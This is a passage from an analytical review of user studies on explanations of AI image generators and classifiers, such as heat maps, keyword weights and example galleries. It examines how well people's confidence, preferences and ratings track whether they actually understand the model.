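The rescaling always sets the lowest weight to zero. Three keywords with raw weights of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 would appear as 0, 0.33 and 0.67, as if one had no effect and another had most of it. The calculation measures how much the picture resembles typical pictures for each keyword, and uses nothing from inside the generator. "Oil painting" would therefore get a high weight in any picture that looks like an oil painting, whatever made it look that way.

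The image gallery shows other images from DiffusionDB whose prompts contain the keyword and are most similar to the original prompt. For a picture of a teddy bear, the gallery had one row of images for "lowpoly style", one for "cubist" and one for "cyberpunk". The rows suggest what each keyword tends to do, but don't show what it did to the teddy bear picture.

### Matching explanations to keywords

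One of the three tasks had right answers. Participants chose between two options each time, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and then rated their confidence from 0 to 10. To compare confidence with accuracy, Evirgen converted the ratings so that 0 became 50% and 10 became 100%. The last two columns below are calculated by subtraction.

| Explanation | What participants had to do | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | Accuracy above chance (points) |
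|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted prompt | Match two altered pictures to their shortened prompts | 73.3% | 65.2% | 8.1 | 15.2 |
| Heat map | Match two maps to two keywords | 89.0% | 65.9% | 23.1 | 15.9 |
| Keyword weights | Tell the tool's weights from random ones | 75.5% | 59.9% | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Image gallery | Match two galleries to two keywords | 93.1% | 78.8% | 14.3 | 28.8 |

People were better than chance at all four. If each explanation received a quarter of the task's 1,892 or so answers, the standard error is about two percentage points, so even the 59.9% for keyword weights is unlikely to be luck. But an accuracy of 66% is lower than it may sound. Suppose people either know the answer or guess. If they know it in a share k of cases, their accuracy is

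a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

For heat maps, k is 0.32, which means participants knew the answer about a third of the time. The material was favourable, because Evirgen had checked in advance that the two maps looked different and had used CLIP to pick keywords with distinguishable effects. Evirgen warns against ranking the explanations by accuracy because some tasks were harder than others.

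The heat map task can't show whether people notice when a map misrepresents the model. The correct answer was the keyword the tool had made the map for. If the map for "cat" covered the cat, participants could easily match it to the word, whether or not the word had influenced that part of the image. The task therefore measures how plausible the maps are, and participants would probably have scored higher with maps drawn by an object detector.

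The answers for redacted prompts are better grounded, because Evirgen had removed the words and generated the pictures. Participants who matched the pictures correctly had usually seen a real difference between them. They still couldn't tell whether the missing word had caused it, because a different random seed or even a neutral rewording can also change a picture. Checking for these effects requires a fixed seed and a neutral rewording for comparison.

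In the keyword-we weights task, participants saw the tool's weights and a random set, and they picked the tool's in three cases out of five. This task came closest to a test with a decoy, which is a deliberately wrong explanation included to see whether people reject it. Evirgen calls the result near-random and says that choosing correctly from the numbers alone is inherently hard. A perfect score would have shown that people could recognise the tool's output, but not that the weights described the generator correctly.

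### How overconfident were they?

Evirgen concluded that participants overestimated their understanding of every explanation. That depends partly on how the ratings are converted. The conversion treats a rating of 5 as 75% confidence, but someone who rates their confidence as 5 out of 10 may mean that they have no idea. If the ratings are instead read directly as percentages, the results change:

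| Explanation | Mean rating out of ten | Read as a percentage | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted prompt | 4.7 | 47% | 65.2% | −18.2 |
| Heat map | 7.8 | 78% | 65.9% | +12.1 |
| Keyword weights | 5.1 | 51% | 59.9% | −8.9 |
| Image gallery | 8.6 | 86% | 78.8% | +7.2 |

On this reading, people were underconfident about redacted prompts and keyword weights. They were still overconfident about heat maps and galleries, most of all about heat maps, so that part of the finding is fairly reliable.

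Heat maps and redacted prompts gave almost the same accuracy, but people felt much surer about the heat maps. Evirgen suggests this is because heat maps are simple to read, whereas with redacted prompts people have to compare pictures to work out a keyword's effect. If so, the extra effort may make people more aware of what they don't know. A heat map always has a brightest spot, and people can easily feel they have understood it.

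### Objects, styles and unfamiliar words

Evirgen also classified the keywords as local or global, and as familiar or "magic". Local keywords, like "cat" or "lamp", affect one part of the picture, and global ones, like "oil painting", affect all of it. Magic keywords, like "trending on artstation" (ArtStation is a website for artists), are ones that Stable Diffusion users add to prompts because they seem to improve the results. The table gives accuracy, with the mean confidence rating in brackets where Evirgen reports it.

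| Explanation | Local | Global | Familiar | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted prompt | 88.2% | 61.3% | 67.0% (4.7) | 62.4% (3.6) |
| Heat map | 83.6% | 60.8% | 69.0% (8.3) | 63.1% (6.7) |
| Keyword weights | 65.6% | 52.9% | 58.3% (6.8) | 60.2% (4.1) |
| Image gallery | 84.6% | 75.5% | 82.0% (9.4) | 77.3% (7.6) |

With redacted prompts, people could usually tell which picture was missing the object named by a local keyword, such as a cat or a lamp. This is encouraging for anyone who wants users to check explanations by comparing pictures, but people did much worse with global keywords, which change the whole image slightly.

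For heat maps, the overall accuracy of 65.9% is much closer to the global figure than to the local one, so most of the questions were probably about global keywords. More questions about objects would have raised the overall score. A low score on global keywords may not be the participants' fault, because nobody can say in advance where the map for "very detailed" should be bright. Even a perfectly faithful map might be impossible to match.

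People were less confident about the magic keywords than the familiar ones, but their accuracy in matching the two kinds did not differ significantly. Their confidence therefore seems to have come partly from knowing the word, which doesn't reliably show that they understood its effect on the image.

### What people preferred

In another task, participants saw a picture, its prompt and two of the four explanations, and chose the explanation they liked better. Each row below shows how often they chose one explanation over each of the others.

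| Chosen explanation | Over redacted prompt | Over heat map | Over keyword weights | Over image gallery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted prompt | – | 48.1% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 26.0% |
| Heat map | 51.9% | – | 52.8% | 33.1% | 45.9% |
| Keyword weights | 75.1% | 47.2% | – | 10.9% | 44.4% |
| Image gallery | 95.1% | 66.9% | 89.1% | – | 83.7% |

People preferred the gallery by a wide margin, with an average of 83.7%, even though it contains no claim about the picture beside it. They liked the redacted prompt least, yet it was the only one of the four explanations that involved changing the prompt and generating again. All eight enthusiasts had worked this way, and Evirgen attributes the contrast between them and the crowd workers to the enthusiasts' experience. Purpose may have mattered too, since the enthusiasts wanted to improve their own prompts, while the crowd workers had no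 prompt to improve and may simply have chosen the more attractive display. Evirgen didn't ask the crowd workers to write better prompts because a pilot study had suggested that people need experience with image generators to do this, even with explanations.

In the remaining task, participants chose between two sets of one to four explanations. On average, they chose single explanations in 35.4% of cases, sets of two in 66.1%, sets of three in 54.1% and the full set in 44.4%. Evirgen concludes that users benefit most from a limited number of explanations, but this task measured only which sets participants preferred, not whether they understood more with two explanations than with one or four.

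The comparison by size is uneven even as a measure of preference. Two sets could share an explanation only if one of them contained all four, so a set of three was compared only with the full set or with the one explanation it left out. If that explanation was the popular gallery, the set of three would have been at a disadvantage that had little to do with its size.

Participants' favourite combination was the gallery with the keyword weights, which they chose in 74.6% of cases, although they had barely been able to tell those weights from random numbers. They may have liked having numbers next to the pictures, and might have liked random ones just as much.

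*The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (2023) presents a method that uses a combination of words to describe how a diffusion model represents a concept. Participants saw six images of a concept and chose one of three descriptions. Of the 160 responses, 70% favored the new method's description and 26.9% favored a caption from BLIP-2, a program that describes pictures. BLIP-2's captions read well but did poorly on the paper's separate measures of faithfulness, so preferences may again be an unreliable guide to how well a description represents the model.

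### Tools that people said they learned from

Lee and colleagues recruited 56 people who were interested in AI image generators but knew little about them. Each person used both the researchers' interactive teaching tool for Stable Diffusion and a popular blog post about the same model, and half started with the blog post. Afterwards, 44 preferred the tool. On a five-point scale, participants rated it higher than the blog post for improving their understanding of how changes to a prompt affect the image (4.16 against 2.86), and for explaining the guidance scale (4.29 against 2.91) and the random seed (4.25 against 2.88).

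Participants also took a three-question quiz after using each tool, to check that they had paid attention. One question asked which guidance scale values the tool offered. Lee and colleagues kept only people who got at least two questions right for each tool, and reported no comparison of the scores. The results therefore show that people felt they had learned more. They may well have been right, because the tool let them change a setting and see what happened, and one participant noticed that the best guidance scale depended on the prompt. But nobody had to predict how a change would affect an image they hadn't seen.

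Auman, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Stable Diffusion for Enhanced Interpretability*, tested a website that produces heatmaps using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts at the output and works back through the network, dividing a relevance score among the parts that contributed at each layer. The website shows the heatmaps for each denoising step, with bar charts of how much each word in the prompt contributed.

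The site's 35 users, 30 of them students, rated their understanding of Stable Diffusion at an average of 1.97 out of 5 before using it and 3.83 after. There was no comparison group, so a text with no heatmaps might have produced the same improvement. Both questions are in the past tense, so participants may have rated their earlier understanding from memory, when they already knew that the researchers hoped for an improvement. The plots and graphs got the lowest rating of any feature, 3.77, so the part of the site that presented the evidence was the hardest to understand.

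In one of the site's own examples, for the prompt "A photo of a cat sitting on a window sill", the bar charts gave nearly all the relevance to "cat" and "sitting" and very little to "window", although the picture showed a window. The model may have drawn the window because of other words in the prompt, or the method may have missed the influence of "window". Users could have tested this by deleting the word and checking whether the new picture still had a window. Auman and colleagues instead asked users whether the colours of the heatmaps were appropriate, and users rated them at 4.30.

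### Tools that people used to make images

A more demanding test is whether people do better at a task with an explanation than without it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) introduced such a test for earlier generative models. People adjust a model's internal settings until its output matches a target, which should be easier if they understand what each setting does. The test distinguished between models that the researchers already knew differed in interpretability, and people's scores agreed with how well they felt they understood the models.

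In *PROMPTCHARM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) also asked people to reproduce target images, this time with Stable Diffusion. Their tool colours each word of the prompt by the attention it receives, and highlights the matching parts of the picture when the user points at a word. Users can also raise or lower the attention to a word, browse a database of styles, repaint parts of the picture and have a program improve the prompt.

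Twelve people, most of them graduate students, each reproduced three images, using a different tool for each. The researchers scored the results with SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in brightness, contrast and structure. Identical images score 1. The average score was 0.648 with the full tool, 0.574 with only the automatic prompt improvement, and 0.479 with a plain text editor. For the simplest image, the full tool scored about the same as the prompt improvement alone (0.708 against 0.707). If the researchers divided the participants evenly, only four people used each tool for each image, so one or two skilled users could have noticeably shifted the averages for an image.

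The full tool added several features at once, so the experiment can't show how much the attention display contributed. On average, participants tried 4.8 style keywords and made 4.3 attention adjustments, and either could account for the better images. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the coloured words were helpful. One said the colours gave information about each word's effect and so helped them decide how to adjust the attention, but attention weights can't show what effect a word had on the image.

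In a second study, another 12 participants made images of their own design and judged the results themselves. Their ratings of how well the images matched their expectations, on a seven-point scale, were 5.9 with the full tool, 4.8 with the prompt improvement and 4.4 with the text editor. One participant wrote a prompt of more than 60 tokens that included a cat, but no cat appeared in the picture. The participant fixed this by raising the attention to "cat". This is better evidence about the word's effect than the colours were, because the participant changed something and saw the result. However, it was only one picture, and the researchers don't say whether the seed stayed the same.

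### Labels made after the picture

*GenTune* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that explains pictures from a newer model, Flux 1.1 Pro Ultra, without using the model's internal signals. The tool is for designers of game and film scenes, who often have a language model expand a short request into a long prompt and then can't tell which phrase produced which part of the picture. When a designer clicks on an object in the picture, one program outlines it and CLIP compares it with a list of labels taken from the prompt. The tool displays the label that fits best and opens the part of the prompt it came from. The designer can also cycle through the other labels in the top five.

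The tool infers these labels from the finished picture, so a car may match "vintage cars" perfectly even if the generator drew it because of "1930s urban street". And because the method chooses from the prompt's labels, it will offer labels even for objects the prompt never mentioned. The researchers list such objects as one cause of wrong labels. Designers in their preliminary interviews had already complained about unexpected objects that nothing in the prompt explained.

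Twenty designers, 15 of them professionals, compared the tool with a version that displayed the same prompts but lacked the labels and the editing features linked to them. They felt they understood the connection between prompt and image significantly better with the full tool. They also finished faster, in an average of 9.2 minutes instead of 12.5, and with fewer rounds of editing. One said the labels helped explain why certain elements appeared in the image. Before every edit, the designers had to find the part of the prompt that matched the element they wanted to change. The researchers report how easy the designers found this, but not how often they identified the right part.

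Nine designers said that the tool increased their trust in generative design tools, even though some of them had seen its labels or edits go wrong. One, who had worked on an image of a laboratory full of bottles and specimens, said that each label seemed plausible but that it was impossible to tell which one was correct. Another found that the labels were sometimes inaccurate and took several attempts to get right. A third lost a building from the picture after editing something else. Their increased trust may be reasonable if the tool is useful enough, but it doesn't show that the labels were true.

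The tool could be used to check its labels properly, because a designer can change the phrase behind a label and generate the picture again from the same seed. When one designer tried to replace a single blackboard with a painting this way, every blackboard became a painting. The designer didn't want that result, but it was good evidence that the phrase controlled the blackboards. Wang and colleagues could have measured how many labels were right by counting how often such an edit changed the labelled object and left the rest of the picture alone. Instead, they used the edits to judge how useful the tool was.

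### Reading a display correctly

In two studies, users answered questions about what a display showed. *PrompTHis* (2024) describes a tool that arranges all the images from a session on a map and connects them with lines that show which words the user added, removed or replaced. Eleven postgraduates used it to study three recorded sessions of 15 to 26 steps, and the researchers scored their answers against lists of expected keywords.

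Participants scored 82% at identifying the themes a session had gone through and 97% at saying which words differed between two groups of images. The second task required almost no understanding of the generator, because participants could read the words. They scored 78% at describing how particular words influenced the images. Some focused on the most striking change and missed that the same word had a different effect in another context.

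This mistake is realistic, and it matters to anyone who checks explanations by looking at pictures. A user who adds "light red" to one prompt and sees a dramatic change may assume that it always has that effect. The 78% doesn't measure the share of claims about words that people get right, because the expected answers were themselves interpretations of recorded sessions in which users explored freely instead of changing one word at a time under controlled conditions.

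All six of the other users interviewed said that grouping images from the same prompt made them more aware of how stable a prompt was. One was surprised by how different these images could be. Another noticed that "light red" seemed to conflict with "Chinese painting" by adding modern elements. The same user traced a series of disappointing images to the phrase "album cover" and got better results after removing it. Showing several images for each prompt makes this kind of reasoning safer, because users can see how much the images vary when the wording stays the same.

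In Xiao and Legrady's pilot study, eight participants with backgrounds in machine learning, visualisation or image generation looked at attention curves and maps from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and answered four questions. For the apple picture, they had to say whether the attention for "apple" or "red" settled first, and which word dominated late in the generation. For the picture of a bird on a branch, they had to say how many phases the generation had, and when the maps for "bird" and "branch" differed most.

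Most participants reported four phases, but the interface draws four named bands for every picture, so they could get the answer by counting the bands. If the interface had divided the same curve into three or six bands, they would probably have reported three or six phases. The answers show that most participants could read the timeline, but not that they had discovered anything about the model. The display could also lead users to believe that the bands are real stages in the generator, and their answers would be the same as those of users who knew the bands were arbitrary.

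The question about the bird and the branch was better, because participants had to find the answer in the data. They often placed the largest difference in the early to middle steps. Several used the curves and maps together, as the tool was meant to encourage. Participants gave median ratings of at least 4 out of 5 to the timeline, the phase bar and the tool's help in understanding the process. Xiao and Legrady call these results formative evidence and make no statistical claims from eight people.

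### Did anyone catch a wrong explanation?

In that pilot, a participant noticed that the tool could load the wrong panel. This accident is the clearest case of a user catching a false explanation. Xiao and Legrady don't say how many others saw the same panel and accepted it. Swapping some panels on purpose and counting the complaints would have given them a small test of error detection.

Only Evirgen deliberately included false explanations, made with random weights, and participants knew that one of the two options was wrong. In ordinary use, nobody warns people that an explanation may be false, so they would probably do worse at spotting one. None of the studies tested whether people would object to a false heatmap or label shown without warning.

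The table shows what each study measured. "Scored" means that the researchers compared people's answers or images with a set standard.

| Study | Participants | Self-rated learning or understanding | Preference | Ratings of usefulness or quality | Scored performance | Detection of wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evirgen | 473 | No, only confidence in answers | Yes | No | Matching explanations to keywords | Only keyword weights against random ones |
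| Lee and colleagues | 56 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the quiz only checked attention | No |
| Auman and colleagues | 35 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues, PromptCharm | 12 and 12 | No | Yes | Yes | Similarity to a target image, first group only | No |
| Wang and colleagues, GenTune | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but they recorded time and rounds of editing | No |
| *PrompTHis* | 11 and 6 | No | No | Yes | Themes, changed words and their influence | No |
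| *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* | 160 responses | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Xiao and Legrady | 8 | Yes | No | Yes | No, but they set four questions about the display | One case, by accident |

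## How well do people judge visual explanations of other AI systems?

Researchers who study image classifiers and decision aids can usually compare people's judgements with a right answer, because a classifier names what is in a photograph and a decision aid recommends an answer. This gives them an advantage over researchers who study image generators. But their participants mostly had to find mistakes in the AI's answers, not in its explanations, and a wrong answer can come with a faithful explanation. Applying their results to image generators therefore takes some inference.

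### Does the map cover the object?

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether saliency maps matched the objects in photographs. The maps came from GradCAM, which roughly marks the regions that mattered most for a classifier's answer. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw the object outlined, along with nine versions of the same map that differed in settings such as the cutoff for showing a value. They selected every version they judged faithful to the object. A third of participants saw the maps as masks, which show only the regions above the cutoff, a third saw them as contour lines, and a third saw them as heatmaps with continuous colours.

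The researchers deliberately chose imperfect maps. Some covered the object but spread well beyond it, some covered only a small part of it, and the rest overlapped it partially. The usual overlap score, intersection over union (IoU), can't distinguish the first two kinds. If an apple fills 20 squares of a grid and the map marks those 20 and 80 others, the IoU is 20/100. The IoU is also 20/100 if the apple fills 100 squares and the map marks only 20 of them.

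On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map was too large and 2.41 when it was too small. The instructions don't obviously explain this difference, because they called for maps that covered most of the object and stayed mostly within it.

The type of display mattered too, though only in combination with other factors. When maps were too large, people accepted an average of 4.24 versions as contours, 3.90 as heatmaps and 2.63 as masks. Better alignment also raised acceptance more for the detailed displays. An increase of 0.1 in IoU added about 0.85 accepted versions for contours and 0.80 for heatmaps, but 0.44 for masks. Zhao and colleagues think that people used the shading to ignore the dimmer regions. One participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks made from the same map.

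Participants preferred higher cutoffs for maps that were too large, because raising the cutoff shrinks the visible region. A designer can therefore make the same map look right or wrong by choosing the cutoff.

Word heatmaps for image generators are also smooth enlargements of coarse grids, so viewers are probably just as forgiving of them, although nobody in this experiment judged one. A forgiving viewer could miss a sign that a word has affected something other than the object it names.

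### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested in *HIVE* whether explanations help people recognise a classifier's mistakes. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the four methods they tested, GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to typical parts of training photographs. ProtoTree does this in a series of yes-or-no steps.

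In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted bird or object so that people had to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge. The table shows how often participants believed the prediction.

| Explanation | Photographs | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference (points) |
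|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM | Varied objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet | Varied objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

In every row, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions, so their belief was weak evidence that a prediction was right. With GradCAM on birds, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.08. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, a prediction that a participant believed has only a 76% chance of being right. With ProtoPNet, the ratio is 1.37 and the chance is 80%.

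Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who see an explanation tend to believe the prediction even if it is wrong. But the researchers had no comparison group without explanations, because that group would have had nothing to judge with the names hidden. Participants may instead have assumed that the classifier was usually right.

A second task made it harder for participants to agree with the classifier by default. They saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would score 25%. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, participants scored 71% with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. When it had misidentified the bird, they scored 26% with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet.

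Participants also had to say which of the four predictions the classifier had made. With GradCAM, they got this right in 54% of the cases where the classifier was wrong. The maps gave them some information about the classifier's choice, but almost none about which bird was in the photograph. This is mildly encouraging for explanations of image generators, because their viewers want to know about the model. But matching a map to the model's answer or to a keyword doesn't show whether the map is faithful.

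People can fail to use an explanation even when it is faithful. BagNet's heatmaps show the values it adds up for each class, and it chooses the class with the highest total. Participants therefore only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They succeeded in 50% of cases when the classifier was right about the bird and 30% when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that the maps for the leading classes look too similar to the human eye. People could easily have the same problem with two similar word heatmaps from an image generator, especially if the tool has scaled them separately.

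When the researchers repeated the tests on varied objects and displayed each object's correct name, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% for GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% for BagNet. They suggest that the name leads people to favour the map that covers the object most neatly. Differences this small could be chance, and in the task with a single prediction, people's confidence had almost no correlation with how well the map located the object. But the idea is worth testing on image generators, because word heatmaps always come with a name.

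*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. It also objects that HIVE sorted the typical parts by class and hid their activation values, which doesn't match the way many of these classifiers work. These objections are a good reason to be cautious about the scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but they apply less to the scores for heatmaps.

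### Following the AI's advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared AI help with and without explanations, a comparison missing from HIVE. Participants made decisions on three datasets with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

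Earlier researchers found that explanations improved people's decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. Anything that makes people follow the AI more often will then tend to improve their decisions, and a false explanation could do this as well as a true one.

This may have happened in one of the more positive experiments. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. People working alone answered 46% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for those given the advice and 74% for those who also saw explanations. The explanations helped, but participants would have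 done just as well by following every recommendation.

The experiment included two kinds of explanation: four photographs of plates that the AI treated as similar, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In a separate experiment, 183 other people saw the same kinds of explanation but predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision users actually face.

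| | Similar plates | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Own decision, AI right: correct answers | 78% | 81% |
| Own decision, AI wrong: correct answers | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |

People who made their own decisions caught more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs, but most of them preferred the lists. In the proxy task, accuracy did not differ and people preferred the photographs, so that task alone would have misled a researcher about both accuracy and preference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

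Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is mental effort. People who predict the AI's decision have to study the explanation, but people making their own decision can skip it and accept the recommendation. The lists took more thought, so people may have checked them less. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

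By this standard, Evirgen's matching tasks for image generators were proxy tasks too, since participants had to study the explanations to answer. Users busy making a picture may look less closely. If so, the scores overstate how well people read explanations in ordinary use, though nobody has measured the difference.

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025) observed what people do when they can ignore an explanation. They recruited 54 people on a college campus to use TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts identify hotel rooms in photographs connected with human trafficking. TraffickCam returns similar photographs, and the user decides which come from the same hotel. Half the participants could also open a heatmap showing which regions contributed most to the similarity of two photographs.

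Seven of the 27 people in the heatmap group never opened a heatmap. The researchers excluded them, along with two people who had left most tasks unfinished. Participants scored 1 if they ranked the correct hotel first, 1/2 if they ranked it second, and so on. On the two difficult searches, the average was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without, not a statistically significant difference. Heatmaps also had no significant effect on time or on confidence overall. With only 19 people left in the heatmap group, 26 in the other and widely varying scores, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Excluding the seven also weakened the comparison, since people who choose to open heatmaps may differ from those who don't.

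Three participants who knew more about how such searches work said they used the heatmap to check what they already thought. One looked at the headboard and lamps first and then opened the heatmap "to confirm my thoughts". This can lead to confirmation bias, because someone who has already decided on a match may accept any bright patch on a shared object as support. The better-informed participants with heatmaps were less confident on the difficult searches than those without (a median rating of 3 versus 4 out of 5), but no less accurate.

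A heatmap can also help someone find a mistake. In one pair of photographs from different hotels, the heatmap highlighted the decorative scarves across the beds, and a closer look showed that their stripes didn't match. The heatmap only showed where to look, and the stripes were the evidence that the hotels were different. A word heatmap could similarly show the user of an image generator where to look for a change after editing the prompt. But both hotel photographs already existed, whereas the user of a generator has to make the second picture before comparing the two.

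Other results are mixed. Wazzan and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen in which heatmaps made people 10% less accurate at predicting a classifier's output, and one by Shitole in which carefully designed maps improved people's causal understanding of a classifier. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which heatmaps helped domain experts find manufacturing defects and read medical images. It also cites a meta-analysis of many studies, which found that explanations improved performance. Experts who know what a defect looks like can check the highlighted spot themselves, which fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when people can verify the answer.

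### Learning from example pictures

The photographs of similar plates were useful because people could see when the AI had mixed up two foods. In one case, it mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. When the AI was wrong, people with these photographs still got 63% right, compared with 46% overall for people who had no AI. People may have learned something from the photographs beyond when to follow the AI's advice, although only 18 people worked without the AI.

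Example pictures also did well in a test of whether people can learn what activates part of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used the classifier Inception V1. Each of its feature maps is a grid of activations that responds to some pattern, such as stripes or part of an object. Feature visualisation, a popular way to show what the pattern is, uses a program to create a synthetic image that activates the feature map as strongly as possible. The researchers compared these synthetic images with ordinary photographs that also strongly activated the feature map.

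Participants studied nine images that strongly activated a feature map and nine that hardly activated it. They then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more, and found out after each answer whether they were correct. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 10 people, nine of each kind | 82% | 92% |
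| Second experiment, 23 people, nine of each kind | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strongly activating image | about 65% | 73% |

People without any reference images scored close to 50%, so both kinds of image helped. The photographs helped more, and people were faster and more confident with them. People's confidence was a fairly good guide to their accuracy, unlike with the heat maps in Evirgen's experiment. Experience with such networks made no significant difference, and neither did whether the researchers picked feature maps at random or chose ones that seemed easy to interpret.

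The task was about as easy as it could be, because one of the two new photographs came from the very top of the range of activation and the other from the very bottom. The scores therefore don't show whether people could judge an ordinary photograph. It may also have been easier to compare photographs with other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to know how a network responds to natural images.

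Another study led by Zimmermann had a less encouraging result. According to Wazzan and colleagues, it found that standard activation maps didn't significantly improve novices' mental models of such networks compared with simpler alternatives.

It would probably help to show people several real examples of pictures that activate a labelled feature in an image generator, and some that don't. This is an inference from a classifier, whose features respond to photographs but don't help to draw them. Even good examples therefore wouldn't show whether a generator's feature produces what its label names.

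### Understanding felt and understanding measured

Borowski and colleagues measured understanding by asking people for predictions and checking them. Other researchers have asked people how well they feel they understand. Truss and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol charts and heatmaps that other tools had produced to explain AI systems, along with some background information, and had it write explanations of them. The 128 participants saw these kinds of charts and heatmaps from seven scenarios, with and without the added text. They rated on five-point scales how well they understood the way the AI made decisions and how much they trusted it.

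Adding the text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. Ratings of understanding rose in all seven scenarios, and rose most among people who had seen the fewest such displays before. The increase in trust was statistically linked to the increase in perceived understanding, but the researchers acknowledge that manipulating perceived understanding separately would have been a stronger test of that link. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure people's mental models objectively, so the experiment can't show whether people actually understood the AI better.

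In HIVE, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at an average of 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task. After they learned their scores, the average fell to 3.5. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody said they had done better.

The hotel study offers slightly better evidence because people had to describe how the search worked in their own words. Fewer people with heatmaps were unsure, and more mentioned that the system computes similarity. However, they may have learned about similarity scores from the feature itself, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the system would return.

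Users of an image generator would probably feel better informed if every heatmap came with a fluent paragraph, whether or not the heatmap was faithful. Misleading explanations can also increase trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people saw either truthful explanations that revealed a model's bias or misleading ones. Those who saw the misleading explanations trusted the same biased model almost ten times as much.

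## What can looking at the image not settle?

Sometimes a true explanation and a false one fit the picture equally well. Even a viewer who avoided all the mistakes in these experiments couldn't then tell them apart without more pictures, access to the model's internals, or the training data.

### Two accounts of one red apple

Suppose that Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a red apple from the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table", and that the apple turns green whenever someone replaces "red" with "green". The colour word controls the apple's colour, but the pictures don't show how. The grid positions inside the apple might take the colour directly from the vector for "red". Or the text encoder might have already mixed the colour into the vector for "apple", and the positions take it from there. Both mechanisms would produce the same red and green apples, so neither picture can show which of these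 happened.

To separate them, a tester can run the text encoder on both prompts, mix the resulting vectors, and generate from the same seed.

| Vector for the colour word | Vector for "apple" | Direct account predicts | Indirect account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the "red" prompt | From the "red" prompt | Red | Red |
| From the "red" prompt | From the "green" prompt | Red | Green |
| From the "green" prompt | From the "red" prompt | Green | Red |
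| From the "green" prompt | From the "green" prompt | Green | Green |

Only the mixed cases distinguish the accounts. If the colours in these cases vary from seed to seed, the model may be using both routes. The tokens after "apple" could also carry the colour, so the tester should take their vectors from a prompt without a colour word, such as "a large apple on a wooden table". If the apple's colour then no longer follows either vector, those later tokens were probably carrying it.

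### How many pictures show a tendency?

A single picture is also weak evidence of what a generator usually does. Take the American-looking house in the study by Rapp and colleagues, and suppose that someone generates more houses to find out whether most of them look American. If a share p of n pictures do, a 95% interval for the true share (Wilson's formula, with z = 1.96) is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

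| Pictures generated | American-looking | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 21% to 100% |
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67% to 73% |

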